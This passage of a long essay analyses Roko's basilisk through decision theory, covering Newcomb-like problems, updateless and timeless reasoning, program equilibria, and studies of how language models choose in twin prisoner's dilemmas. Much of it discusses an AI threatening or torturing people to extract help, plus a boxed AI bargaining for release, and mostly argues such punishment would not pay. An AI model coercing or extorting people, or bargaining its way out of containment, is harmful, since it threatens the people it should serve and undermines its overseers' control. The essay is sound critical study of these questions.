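Then he considers a threat. The farmer and his neighbour share a lane, and she wants to stop helping to maintain it. The farmer threatens to stop maintaining it too, although he needs the lane himself. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he has no usable lane and is worse off than if he had never threatened her. The same comparison that gave him reason to keep his promise therefore gives him reason not to carry out his threat. Parfit (2001) explains that, on the revised view, you must have had reason to think a disposition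 would make your life go better, and you must still have reason to think you were right.

Gauthier left one exception, which is the part of his paper most useful to a defender of the basilisk. A firm might have a policy of starting a price war against any competitor that undercuts it. Gauthier thinks it is rational for the firm to fight a price war that loses money if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. He rules out "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. The basilisk's threat isn't apocalyptic for the AI. Suppose that out of 100 people, one helped out of fear and 99 refused. If the AI gained 100 units from the one who helped and would lose 99 by punishing the others, it would still come out 1 unit ahead.

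But this works only if the AI's policy produced the help. The firm's competitors knew about its policy before they set their prices, whereas the AI adopts its policy after the frightened person has helped. She was responding to an argument she had read, and the AI would have her 100 units even if it had never considered punishing anyone. So it gets 1 unit with the policy and 100 without it. A defender who counts her help as a benefit of the policy has to show that the two are linked non-causally, which is the third premise.

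### What an AI gains by rewriting itself

An AI might be able to change how it makes decisions, which Kavka's nation found very hard to do. Making promises and threats that others believe is useful, so an AI that starts out with causal decision theory would probably want to rewrite itself to keep its promises and carry out its threats. That might seem to suggest that any superintelligence will end up reasoning like Bob.

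Suppose an AI that uses causal decision theory faces Newcomb's problem and learns that the predictor will examine its code tomorrow and then fill the boxes. Rewriting itself today to take only the opaque box will cause the predictor to put $1 million in that box. The AI will then get $1 million instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000.

Now suppose the predictor examined the code yesterday. The million is already there or it isn't, so an AI that rewrites itself to take one box just loses the $1,000 in the other. A causal AI would therefore rewrite itself to take one box if the prediction came after the rewrite, and both boxes if it came before.

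The same goes for threats. The AI might commit itself to carrying out any threat it makes from now on, if it expects others to find out and give in. But it gains nothing by committing to punish people for what they decided before it existed. Committing to its future threats could make the AI very dangerous to people who deal with it later, but they would be facing an ordinary threat.

A defender can reply that the AI may never have followed causal decision theory. Its designers might give it a logical decision theory, or it might acquire one in training before it can rewrite itself. That is possible, but a causal AI could fully understand updateless agents without wanting to become one where the past is concerned. So intelligence alone wouldn't produce the punishing policy, which would have to come from how people build the AI.

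An early, weak version of the AI might exist while people are still deciding whether to help it become more powerful, and it might commit itself to punishing those who don't. That commitment could influence them as an ordinary threat does, but only if they found out about it. The AI's operators would then know about it too and could switch the AI off. The commitment would also come too late to influence anyone who had already decided.

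### A machine built to punish

The AI would need no further use for punishment if its builders made punishment one of its goals. Kavka's list of ways to make a threat believable includes "machines programmed to retaliate automatically", and a basilisk could be one of them. If it values punishing a refuser at 5 units and loses 1 unit by carrying out the punishment, it gains a net 4 units each time, however long ago the refusal was. Backward reasoning about the AI's choice can't rule this out. That leaves the question of why anyone would build such a machine.

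One motive would be to recruit help. A group could announce that the AI it is building will punish everyone who doesn't contribute. But this would be an ordinary threat by living people, and the public could respond by calling the police. A commenter on Roko's post pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob.

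The builders would have the same credibility problem as the AI, but before its launch. Once the AI is nearly finished, they have had all the help they are going to get. Leaving in the goal of punishing people would gain them nothing more, and would release an AI that tortures people and might harm the builders too. They would do better to remove the goal before launch, and the people they were threatening can work that out. To make the threat credible, the builders would need to make the goal impossible to remove and prove to outsiders that they had done so.

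Builders might also act out of fear. Someone who expects others to build the basilisk anyway might want to be on record as having helped. In principle this could sustain itself, like a bank run, with everyone joining in because they expect everyone else to. But whoever is about to finish first can leave the punishment out. If that AI is then powerful enough to stop anyone from building a basilisk, it removes the danger the builders feared, and they would need some other reason to build one themselves.

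The hardest motive to rule out is malice, or a belief that people who didn't help deserve to suffer. Decision theory can't show that nobody will ever think like that. But people who wanted to build a torturer could aim it at anyone, including members of a religion they oppose or supporters of a rival project. Reading Roko's argument doesn't obviously make you a more likely target than those groups. If you thought such people were close to succeeding, you would have a strong reason to try to stop them.

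### Whether a benevolent AI could justify it

Roko's own AI had a moral motive to punish, which was to save more lives by arriving sooner. Suppose that fear of punishment brings the AI forward by one day, that this lets it save all of the 150,000 people who die in a day, and that it then punishes 1,000 donors who gave too little. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce, might weigh 1,000 ruined lives against 150,000 saved ones and approve. This is what Roko meant when he called the punishment unjust but utilitarian.

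Making a threat and carrying it out are different acts, and a utilitarian has to judge them separately. Making the threat might save lives if people hear it before they decide, but torturing 1,000 people afterwards saves nobody. Kavka noticed that forming the intention to retaliate can be a duty that "cannot be performed by a rational utilitarian". The objection is stronger for Roko's AI because it is benevolent. A paperclip maximiser would lose only some computing power by torturing people, while a benevolent AI would also count their suffering as a harm. Roko did see that utilitarianism wasn't enough by itself, since he said CEV might punish people if it were an "acausal decision-maker".

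Even if he is right that the link exists, the moral case has a problem, which RationalWiki's editors mention in passing. If the AI can copy donors to punish them, it can presumably also copy people who died before it arrived. If a copy really is the original person, the AI can bring back many of the people whose deaths were supposed to justify the torture. If a copy is someone else, those deaths are final, but the AI would be torturing somebody who never refused to give anything.

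This problem doesn't arise for donors who are still alive when the AI arrives, but the AI could motivate them with a reward instead of a punishment. It could plan to give generous donors something that nobody else gets, and anyone able to foresee the punishment should be able to foresee the reward too. An AI that cares about the people involved would need a very good reason to choose torture over a reward, even though fear might motivate some people more strongly than hope.

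Yudkowsky argues that an AI that punished people this way wouldn't be benevolent. He uses "Friendly" AI to mean one that preserves human values, which torture and blackmail violate. In a statement that RationalWiki quotes, he puts the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people for not helping it exist at "~0". He adds that if he ever expected a particular design to do this, "I would just build a different AI instead".

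The first part of this argument has considerable merit. CEV was meant to follow humanity's considered wishes, not to add up happiness and suffering, and most people dislike the idea of torturing a few for the benefit of the many. RationalWiki's editors mention Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and point out that most readers don't want to live there.

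Still, people accept harsh punishments when they think these deter crime, and Yudkowsky himself has argued that you should torture one person for 50 years if it would spare enough people a speck of dust in the eye. He therefore can't rule out all torture for the greater good, and has to claim that humanity, on reflection, would reject torturing people who had supported the project but given too little. That seems very likely. But nobody has worked out CEV in enough detail to derive what it would recommend, so his "~0" is a judgement about human values on which he and Roko disagreed.

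The second part of Yudkowsky's answer is closer to Roko's position than it sounds. They disagreed about whether CEV would torture anyone, but both thought the designers should build a different AI if it would.

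## Whether a later choice can matter to an earlier one

The case against punishment assumed that the AI considers only what its actions can cause. A defender of Roko's argument who drops that assumption has to explain how else the AI's decision could matter to people who chose before it existed. Popular accounts mix up three answers: that the future causes the past, that the AI's choice is evidence about what people chose, and that both choices come from the same reasoning. Roko's argument doesn't need the future to cause the past, so pointing out that causes come before their effects doesn't refute it.

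### Backward causation

Travellers are booking hotel rooms in Luxor for August 2027, when a total solar eclipse will pass over the city. Astronomers can predict the eclipse because they know the motions of the Earth and the Moon that will cause it. The bookings depend on that prediction, so the eclipse itself doesn't cause them. Alice's payment to Bob works in the same way, with his code in place of those motions. In both cases, every cause comes before its effect.

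The philosopher Michael Dummett asked in "Bringing About the Past" (1964) whether trying to affect the past makes sense. He imagined a tribe that sends its young men to prove their courage by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even though the hunt is already over during the last two.

The fact that the men have already either been brave or not doesn't show that the chief's dancing is pointless. Dummett noticed that people use the same argument against taking shelter in an air raid, saying that the bomb will either kill you or it won't, so sheltering is pointless. Since that argument fails for the future, we need a better one to show that the chief can't affect the past.

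Dummett's better argument is a test in which we ask the chief to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he dances, that is a case of dancing without earlier bravery. If he repeatedly finds that he can't dance on these occasions, then dancing isn't fully in his power. Dummett concluded that the chief can't keep all three of his beliefs: that his dancing is correlated with the men's earlier bravery, that he can dance whenever he likes, and that he can find out what happened on the hunt whatever he intends to do. A superintelligence with access to old bank records and emails is like a chief who has already heard from the observers.

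David Lewis explained in "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979) why we normally think the future depends on the present and the past doesn't. When we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we usually keep history as it was until just before the act, make a small change, and let events run on from there. Suppose the AI spares Alice, who refused to help. If it had punished her instead, she would still have refused. Her refusal left many traces, such as those in her bank balance and in other people's memories, and we don't imagine all of them away.

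Lewis allowed that we sometimes reason backwards from a changed act to what must have led up to it, which he called backtracking. For example, we might reason that if the AI had been the sort to punish, Alice would have seen that in its code and paid. Lewis thought this reading of "if" needed a special context, and he built causal decision theory on the ordinary reading. The defender wants the AI to choose by something like backtracking, which is controversial but doesn't involve time travel.

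### Evidence without shared reasoning

A choice can be evidence of something even if the two share no reasoning. In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses a case in which you may have termites, which would cost you $1 million. An accurate predictor finds out whether you do, and sends you a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay her $1,000 when the letter arrives. If you get the letter and pay, you almost certainly don't have termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

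Paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, though, because the infestation doesn't depend on a copy of your reasoning. A person who is willing to pay only gets more letters. Logical decision theorists throw the letter away. Carlsmith is otherwise sympathetic to evidential decision theory, but he thinks this case counts heavily against it.

The same gap can arise with the basilisk. Perhaps ruthless AIs tend to come from frightened societies, where many people donate to AI projects for their own reasons. An AI's decision to punish would then be some evidence that people had helped it, even if none of them had thought about its punishments. An evidential AI might count that as a reason to punish, but a logical AI wouldn't. It would need people whose choices depended on a model of its decision, as Alice's did on a model of Bob's. This is why Roko's defenders stress that Alice knows Bob's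 code.

### The basilisk as a Newcomb problem

Making Alice the predictor and Bob the chooser matters considerably because it swaps the roles of the powerful and weak parties.

| | Newcomb's problem | The basilisk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts, and acts first | The predictor, who fills the box or leaves it empty | The human, who helps or doesn't |
| Who acts later | The human in front of the boxes | The AI |
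| What the later party hopes to have gained | $1 million | Help in coming into existence |
| What the later party has to give up | The $1,000 | The cost of punishing people who refused |
| What the later party knows when acting | Not whether the million is there | Who helped and who didn't |

In this argument, you are the one making the prediction. The unusual decision theory has to link the AI's later decision to your earlier one, and that link depends on your predicting what the AI will do. Many readers cast the AI as the predictor instead, because it is clever and because it simulates people in most retellings. But an AI that works out in 2090 what you did in 2026 isn't predicting, since you have already acted. If it is going to punish refusal, your refusal causes your punishment in the ordinary way, and you don't need an unusual decision theory to be afraid of it.

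Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's record of accuracy. We accept that record because the story stipulates it, and because it's easy to imagine a very powerful mind predicting a simpler one. The basilisk argument instead requires a human to predict a superintelligence. Even a rough prediction might be enough, but it has to depend on what the AI would really decide. Suppose Alice is so frightened that she would give in to Bob, the AI, whatever his code said. Then Bob is like someone facing a predictor who puts the million in the box for everybody, and even a convinced one-boxer should take both boxes from such a predictor.

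In the last row of the table, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem do so without knowing what it contains.

### Once the AI knows who helped

Suppose again that the AI gains 100 units if Alice helped and loses 1 if it punishes her. The AI exists but hasn't yet looked up what she did. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she helped if it is an AI that punishes refusal, and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. The two chances differ because we are granting the defender the disputed link between Alice's choice and the AI's.

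Before the AI checks the records, a policy of punishing refusal is worth 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × 1, or 9.1 units, and a policy of never punishing is worth 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. The AI then checks the records and finds that Alice refused. The chance that she helped is now zero, whatever the AI does next.

| | Before the AI looks | After it learns that she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Punish refusal | 9.1 | −1 |
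| Never punish | 5 | 0 |

Once an evidential AI has seen her choice, it decides by the right-hand column and spares her. Punishing her would have been good news while her choice was in doubt, but it can't be news about a choice the AI already knows. Evidential decision theory then no longer helps the defender, because it implies, as causal decision theory does, that punishing a known refuser is a waste.

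Even if the AI isn't certain that she refused, it can have an evidential reason to punish only if the chance that she helped, given that it punishes, is above the 1 in 101 that Bob needed earlier. If it would still be 99.5 per cent sure of her refusal after deciding to punish, it has no such reason, however strong the link once was.

By its own standards, an evidential AI should commit itself to the policy before it looks, if it can do so while the left-hand column still applies. But it would probably learn a great deal about human history before it could think about decision theory, since today's language models get their abilities from training on human writing. It would also know roughly when and how people built it, and so roughly how much help it had. It might still know little about particular people, so early commitment isn't completely ruled out.

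An updateless AI still chooses by the left-hand column after it has looked. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how odd that is. In the usual version, the predictor puts $1 million in one box if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other behind when you see the million. An AI looking at a refuser is like a player who sees no million. In a version that matches the AI's position, she puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you find the other box empty.

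Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time. If your policy is to leave the $1,000 when the other box is empty, you find the million 99 times in 100 and take both boxes, which gets you $1,001,000. The other time you get nothing, so you average $990,990. If your policy is to take the $1,000 when the other box is empty, you average $11,000. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it finds the other box empty, while causal and evidential agents take it.

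A basilisk that tortures a refuser is in the same position as the agent who walks away with nothing. It gives something up to follow a policy in a case where the policy failed. The refusers either never modelled it, modelled it wrongly, or predicted the punishment and refused anyway. Punishing them makes sense only as part of a policy that influenced somebody else.

### Counterfactual mugging

The puzzle in which God tosses a coin and asks for $5 on heads is a version of counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. It is the clearest example of the behaviour the argument's defender needs, because an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

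God's offer guarantees that the chance of tails was one half and that God really would have paid. The AI has neither guarantee, so it has to estimate how much help its policy brought in, and that estimate depends on how much it pretends not to know.

An updateless AI could set aside only the fact that Alice refused, and remember everything it has learned about people in general. Suppose it has learned that hardly anyone acted on the basilisk argument, so that a punishing AI could expect help from 5.5 per cent of people instead of 5. Punishing is then worth 5.5 − 0.945, or about 4.6 units, less than the 5 units from never punishing, so the AI would punish no one.

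Or the AI could set aside the history as well, and ask which policy looks best across all the ways people might respond to a future torturer, including trying to stop anyone from building it. If the punishing policy was worth 9.1 units before counting a 5 per cent chance of a backlash that would make the AI lose 100 units, it would be worth only 4.1 after counting it. A large enough estimate of the backlash would make the policy a net loss. Being updateless makes it possible for an AI to have a reason to punish, but whether it has one depends on how people would respond.

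Carlsmith thinks this is a serious problem for updateless theories in general. Should you follow the policy you would have chosen last week, as a child, or before you were born? He half-jokingly suggests that an agent who follows a policy from far enough back might end up carving statues as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods.

He also gives a version without a coin. Omega, a predictor, asks you for $1,000 because a certain digit of pi is odd. If it had been even, she would have given you $1 million, provided she predicted that you would pay in the odd case. There is no branch of the universe in which the digit is even, so you can't console yourself, as you could with a coin, that another version of you is getting rich. The basilisk may be in the same position. If people don't respond to the prospect of punishment, it would be torturing them to get help that no version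 of it ever receives.

Retellings often trace the punishing policy to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, but the theory he published doesn't fully support it. A timeless agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of every instance of its computation, but it first updates on what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging it therefore keeps its money, because the coin has already landed heads and nothing it computes affects the coin. Wei Dai's updateless theory differs in that the agent doesn't update on its observations before choosing.

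Alice's refusal is a harder case than the coin. If she really modelled the AI, her choice depended on the output the AI is now choosing. A timeless agent will spare her if it treats her refusal as a fixed fact, but it will reason like an updateless agent if it thinks she would have acted differently had its output been different. Only the formal algorithm, which Yudkowsky's paper left for later, could determine which way a timeless agent reasons. So we can't yet conclude that timeless decision theory either implies the basilisk or rules it out.

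### Whether anyone controls the past

Linked choices matter here only if choices in different places are sometimes linked in a way that ought to affect what someone does. Carlsmith's main argument for such links starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical computer programs that are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs. You are one of the programs. You can send your twin $1 million or take $1,000 for yourself, and you care only about your own money.

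Say you begin 99 per cent sure that your twin will take the $1,000 rather than send you a million. A causal decision theorist calculates that taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000 on average and sending the million is worth $10,000, since either way there is a 1 per cent chance that the twin sends you a million. But if you send the million, so will your twin, and you will get a million dollars. Carlsmith therefore objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect. He adds that if you want some words to appear on your twin's whiteboard, light-years away, you only have to write them on your own.

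The same goes for the past. Suppose somebody copied your program on Monday, and you choose on Friday. Your choice settles what the copied program was always going to do with Friday's inputs. Carlsmith thinks you control what happened on Monday, without changing it, in roughly the sense that you control the future in a deterministic world, where the future is just as fixed.

A reader commenting on *Can you control the past?* objects that if it's impossible for the twins to choose differently, it's also impossible for them to choose anything except what the copied program outputs, so only one result was ever available. That is true, but the same reasoning would also show that you don't control which button you press yourself.

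Logical decision theorists tend to accept Carlsmith's advice but dislike his description of the link as control. Two pocket calculators that both show 144 for 12 × 12 don't control each other. In a comment on the essay, Nesov recommends thinking of the agent as the algorithm that its instances carry out, rather than as one instance controlling the rest. This makes the link less mysterious and shows how little an agent and a predictor need to share. A predictor may be able to tell that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard.

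This helps the basilisk's defender, who needs Alice and the superintelligence to share only one short piece of reasoning about punishment, even though they are otherwise nothing like twins. But it also hurts the argument, because the two face such different situations. Carlsmith thinks small differences between the twins, such as the colour of their hats, might not break the link between their choices. He points out that learning that your twin has already chosen is a greater threat to the link, since some people who learn it will decide that they may as well take the money. The AI is in a similar position because it knows that Alice has already chosen.

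Causal decision theorists have answers to all of this. A friend who could see into the opaque box in Newcomb's problem would tell you that you would be richer taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one held. One-boxers do end up with more money, but on this view that is because the predictor gives better options to people who are about to choose badly. Both sides agree that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction can make you richer, just as believing that Paris is in Ohio could if somebody were paying millions for that belief.

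Some causal decision theorists may be able to accept that the past depends on present choices without abandoning their theory. Arif Ahmed devised a pair of bets on whether the past was such as to cause you to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if that is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first pays better either way, but taking it makes the statement false, so you lose $1, while taking the second makes it true, so you win $1. Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Cian Dorr has made a strong case that in a deterministic world the past does depend on what we do now, in the sense that it would have been different if we had acted differently. A causal decision theory built on that sort of dependence could recommend the winning bet in cases like Ahmed's. It wouldn't follow that Alice would have helped, because the past could differ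 in microscopic ways and still contain her refusal.

The objection most relevant to the basilisk is a principle William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of what each option will get it should choose the one that gets it the most. The AI knows that Alice refused, and punishing her would certainly leave it 1 unit worse off, so by this principle it should not punish her. Logical decision theorists reply with the case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is an excellent judge of people will take him to the city only if he will pay $10,000 on arrival. At the cash machine, he seems certain to be better off keeping the money. But if he were someone who would keep it, an accurate driver would have left him in the desert, so when he considers not paying, he should imagine having died there.

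This is a good reply for the hitchhiker, who pays because paying is consistent with the situation he is in. The AI, however, has a record of Alice's refusal, and its reason to punish her depends on reasoning as if that record did not exist. An updateless agent will reason this way without contradicting itself, but doing so is stranger than cooperating with a twin, and someone can accept everything Carlsmith says about twins without accepting this reasoning.

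Carlsmith himself is cautious about the idea. He asks whether you should be kinder today in the hope that the guards in First World War prison camps were kinder too, since you and they are all human and may make decisions in loosely similar ways. He leaves open how strong such links are, and advises against doing things that look stupid by normal standards because of them. That advice seems to apply to tormenting yourself over a future AI or giving it your savings.

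### How language models choose

In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions to test how language models reason about Newcomb-like situations. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models that scored better on general tests.

The current version of the dataset, DTBench, has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about what a model would choose or recommend. Random guessing gets 40 per cent of the first group right, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was getting 98 per cent of them right by August 2026. Differences between the best models' answers no longer come from ignorance of the theories.

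Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested behaviour more directly by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and telling each one how similar the other player was to itself, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, and their switch to cooperation was complete somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of runs, and went back to defecting as similarity rose further.

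The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that cooperating was best for themselves. They argued more often that both players would reach the same conclusion when the other player was more similar to them. But in a further test, Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. This counts against the expectation that AIs will cooperate only where a real link exists between the players.

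These results don't cover punishing someone after the fact. For that, we would want to know whether models are updateless, which DTBench barely measures. People who work on the benchmark explain in the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that only a few of its questions, such as counterfactual mugging and the hitchhiker, separate ordinary evidential decision theory from the updateless theories. They hope to add more. A model can score as strongly evidential on the current questions and still spare every refuser it knows about.

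In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct one 100 times out of 100. This need not be a bad sign, even though functional decision theory belongs to the family that Roko drew on. The models' training data includes a great deal of text by people who favour the theory, including Yudkowsky, who nevertheless rejects the basilisk. Naming a theory also doesn't show that a model would follow it when that required a real sacrifice.

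The experiment's main result was that such preferences can change quickly. The researchers trained another model, Kimi K2.6, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. They scored each answer by how well it did against the other answers in a group of 16, and reinforced the ones that beat the group's average. If half the group cooperates, a cooperator averages slightly less than zero points and a defector slightly more than one, so the training rewards defection even though everybody would do better if they all cooperated. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct, including when nobody had mentioned a prisoner's dilemma. If so little training can shift a model towards causal decision theory, under which the basilisk has no reason to punish anyone, today's models' answers are a poor guide to what a future superintelligence will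 do.

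## Whether humans know enough about the AI to be threatened by it

Even if the AI reasons like Bob, and its later choice can in principle matter to an earlier one, someone in the present must still be able to predict that choice. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can. In a 2014 statement reproduced in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they were trying to be. In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, he had already said that a superintelligence would have a motive to follow through only if people thought about it in enough detail, and that he wasn't sure even he knew enough.

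This objection works against an AI that follows a logical decision theory, unlike the complaint that punishment comes too late.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

The AI wants help and would punish people only to get more of it. If you already believe the threat, the AI does best by taking your help and then punishing nobody. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best when the other cooperates because they think "they will cooperate only if I do", and is then betrayed. In the basilisk's case, the AI betrays you by not punishing the people who refused to help.

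A human can prevent this only by telling a real punisher from a bluffer and helping only the real punisher. Yudkowsky asks why anyone would make that effort. Two agents who want to trade each have a reason to learn about the other, but the target of a threat who learns to recognise real punishers gives them a reason to punish.

Raemon thinks a person vaguely imagining a future AI couldn't model it closely enough to make a specific deal with it, and guesses that doing so would take something like a planet-sized brain. A commenter on the post wasn't convinced. The commenter suggested that the AI might reason that torture slightly raises the chance that you will cooperate, and that even a slight rise might be worth the resources if your help is valuable enough. The commenter asked for someone to point out the mistake in this argument.

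### When punishing pays

The commenter is right that a slight rise could be enough, so we need to know what the rise depends on. Let *G* be what the AI gains if a person helps, and *c* what it loses by punishing someone who doesn't. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the person helps if the AI would really punish refusal, and *q*₀ the chance that they help if it wouldn't. Then the AI's two policies are worth, on average:

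- punish refusal: *q*₁*G* − (1 − *q*₁)*c*
- never punish: *q*₀*G*

Punishing pays only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*G* > (1 − *q*₁)*c*.

The left-hand side is the value of the extra help the policy brings. The right-hand side is the expected loss from punishing people who refuse anyway. For an AI with a logical decision theory, the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ must come from people responding to what the AI would do, not from a coincidental correlation.

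When Bob needed only one Alice in a hundred to give in, *q*₀ was zero because Alice could read his code and would keep her money if it showed that he was bluffing. People who can't read the AI's code can't check this. Suppose that 1,000 people read about the basilisk on a website and 100 of them are scared into helping. The website would have been the same if the AI that eventually arrives is a bluffer, so *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 10 per cent. The first row below shows the AI's average result per person with *G* at 100 units and *c* at 1.

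| Who helps | Punish refusal | Never punish |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people, whatever the AI would do | 9.1 | 10 |
| 90% of people, whatever the AI would do | 89.9 | 90 |
| 11% if it would punish, 10% if it wouldn't | 10.11 | 10 |

In the second row, the argument has terrified nearly everyone, but the AI still does better by never punishing. In the third row, few people are afraid, but one person in a hundred can tell what the AI would do and acts on it, which is enough to make punishing worthwhile.

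To separate fear from knowledge, suppose people conclude that the AI will punish them with probability *a* if it really would, and with probability *b* if it is bluffing. Those who reach this conclusion then help out of fear with probability *f*. The difference *q*₁ − *q*₀ is *f*(*a* − *b*). More frightening stories can raise *f*, or raise *a* and *b* together, but they can't make *a* larger than *b*. For that, people need some information about the AI's real policy, and today there is no AI to examine. The answer to Raemon's commenter is therefore that torturing people raises the chance of cooperation only if they could have noticed that the AI wasn't going to do it.

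### A huge gain and a tiny cost

The defender's best reply is that *q*₁ − *q*₀ is small but not zero. An AI that wants to control the reachable universe might place enormous value on even a slightly better chance of existing, and it could punish someone with a tiny fraction of its computing power. Suppose that *G* is 10²⁴ times *c* and that few people help. Punishing then pays if *q*₁ − *q*₀ is greater than about 10⁻²⁴, and the defender can doubt that anyone could be so sure that humans have no insight at all into what the AI would do. Punishing at random would take even less computing power, though an AI that punishes in one world in 10,000 is harder to tell from one that never does.

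Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered the same number in a different setting, a dialogue about people who have a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and hope to release it in return for a share of the universe. His imagined questioner lowers the demand to a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, and asks whether the AI could really assign a probability below 10⁻²⁴ to the humans' decision depending on whether it would honor the deal. Soares answers, "Frankly: yes." A LessWrong user later retold this to Horosphere as an exchange about punishment and gave the answer as "Flatly: yes".

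Soares's reason is that the AI can examine the evidence afterwards. It needs a lot of evidence, because a chance of 10⁻²⁴ is about the chance that 80 coin tosses all come up heads. But it may have brain scans, or records of the humans failing to look at the part of its code that mattered. Soares grants that people have some chance of telling good AIs from bad ones in general, but the AI cares whether these people's decision depended on what its own code implied.

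His argument applies even more strongly to the basilisk, because the people in the dialogue at least had the AI in front of them. The basilisk could also plan to punish only those refusers who had really worked out its decision. It would lose no help by sparing everyone else, since their choices never depended on its policy.

Still, 10⁻²⁴ is an extraordinary degree of confidence. Decision theorists still dispute what it means for one decision to depend on another, and a brain scan can't settle that. An AI might sensibly allow a larger chance that it has misunderstood this. If so, Soares is too quick to answer "yes".

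But the AI's doubt doesn't automatically favour punishing, because a tiny effect on people's behaviour could help or hurt the AI. If people had some faint sense of what the AI would do, they might try harder to stop a real punisher. Suppose that *G* is 10²⁴ units, *c* is 1 unit, and *q*₁ − *q*₀ is equally likely to be 2 × 10⁻²⁴ or −2 × 10⁻²⁴. Punishing then gains the AI 1 unit in the first case and loses it 3 in the second. On average it loses 1 unit, which is the cost of the punishment. Making *G* larger multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain, so the defender still needs a reason to think that people would help a real punisher more than a bluffer.

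### Programs that can read each other's code

Computer programs can have access to the kind of information about each other that people lack about the AI. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes open-source games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

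The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get $10 each. If you submit anything else, your opponent's CliqueBot will defect and you will get at most $1. You can't pretend to be a CliqueBot, because the other program reads your code.

CliqueBot is fragile because a trivial difference in the code makes it defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot. It searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

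When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, which Critch's discussion of acausal trade also relied on, breaks the deadlock:

1. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If there is a proof of this statement, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, because it follows from FairBot's code.
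4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if the two programs have different code, and neither can get the other to cooperate while defecting itself, as long as the formal system proves only truths. Real computers can't search through endless proofs, but Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the method to programs with limited resources.

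FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could defect and get $15. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this weakness. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats a program that always defects, and it defects if it can't prove that the opponent would defect there. Someone who helps the basilisk out of fear, whatever it would really do, resembles the program that cooperates with everybody. An AI that reasons like PrudentBot will take the help and save the resources it would have used to punish.

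Another approach is to run the opponent's code without trying to understand it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, cooperating if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. If the probability of cooperating outright is 1 per cent, the chain averages about 100 levels. This method works even if the code is hard to interpret, but it requires access to the code.

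These methods can support threats too. A commenter on *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* suggested testing acausal blackmail on a computer program, so that every step of its reasoning would be explicit. A simple version works. Let Alice be a program that pays if she can prove that Bob will punish refusal, and let Bob be a program that punishes refusal if he can prove that Alice will pay. Both proofs exist, by the same reasoning that makes two FairBots cooperate, so Alice pays and Bob never needs to punish her. A programmer could write Alice to refuse threats instead, but Yudkowsky's objection about knowledge no longer applies once she can read Bob's code.

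Now suppose Alice can read only part of the code, or none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this sort of partial transparency. Each program is given probabilities for the programs it might be facing. The opponent's real code determines these probabilities, but other code may produce the same ones. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated populations where successful programs multiplied.

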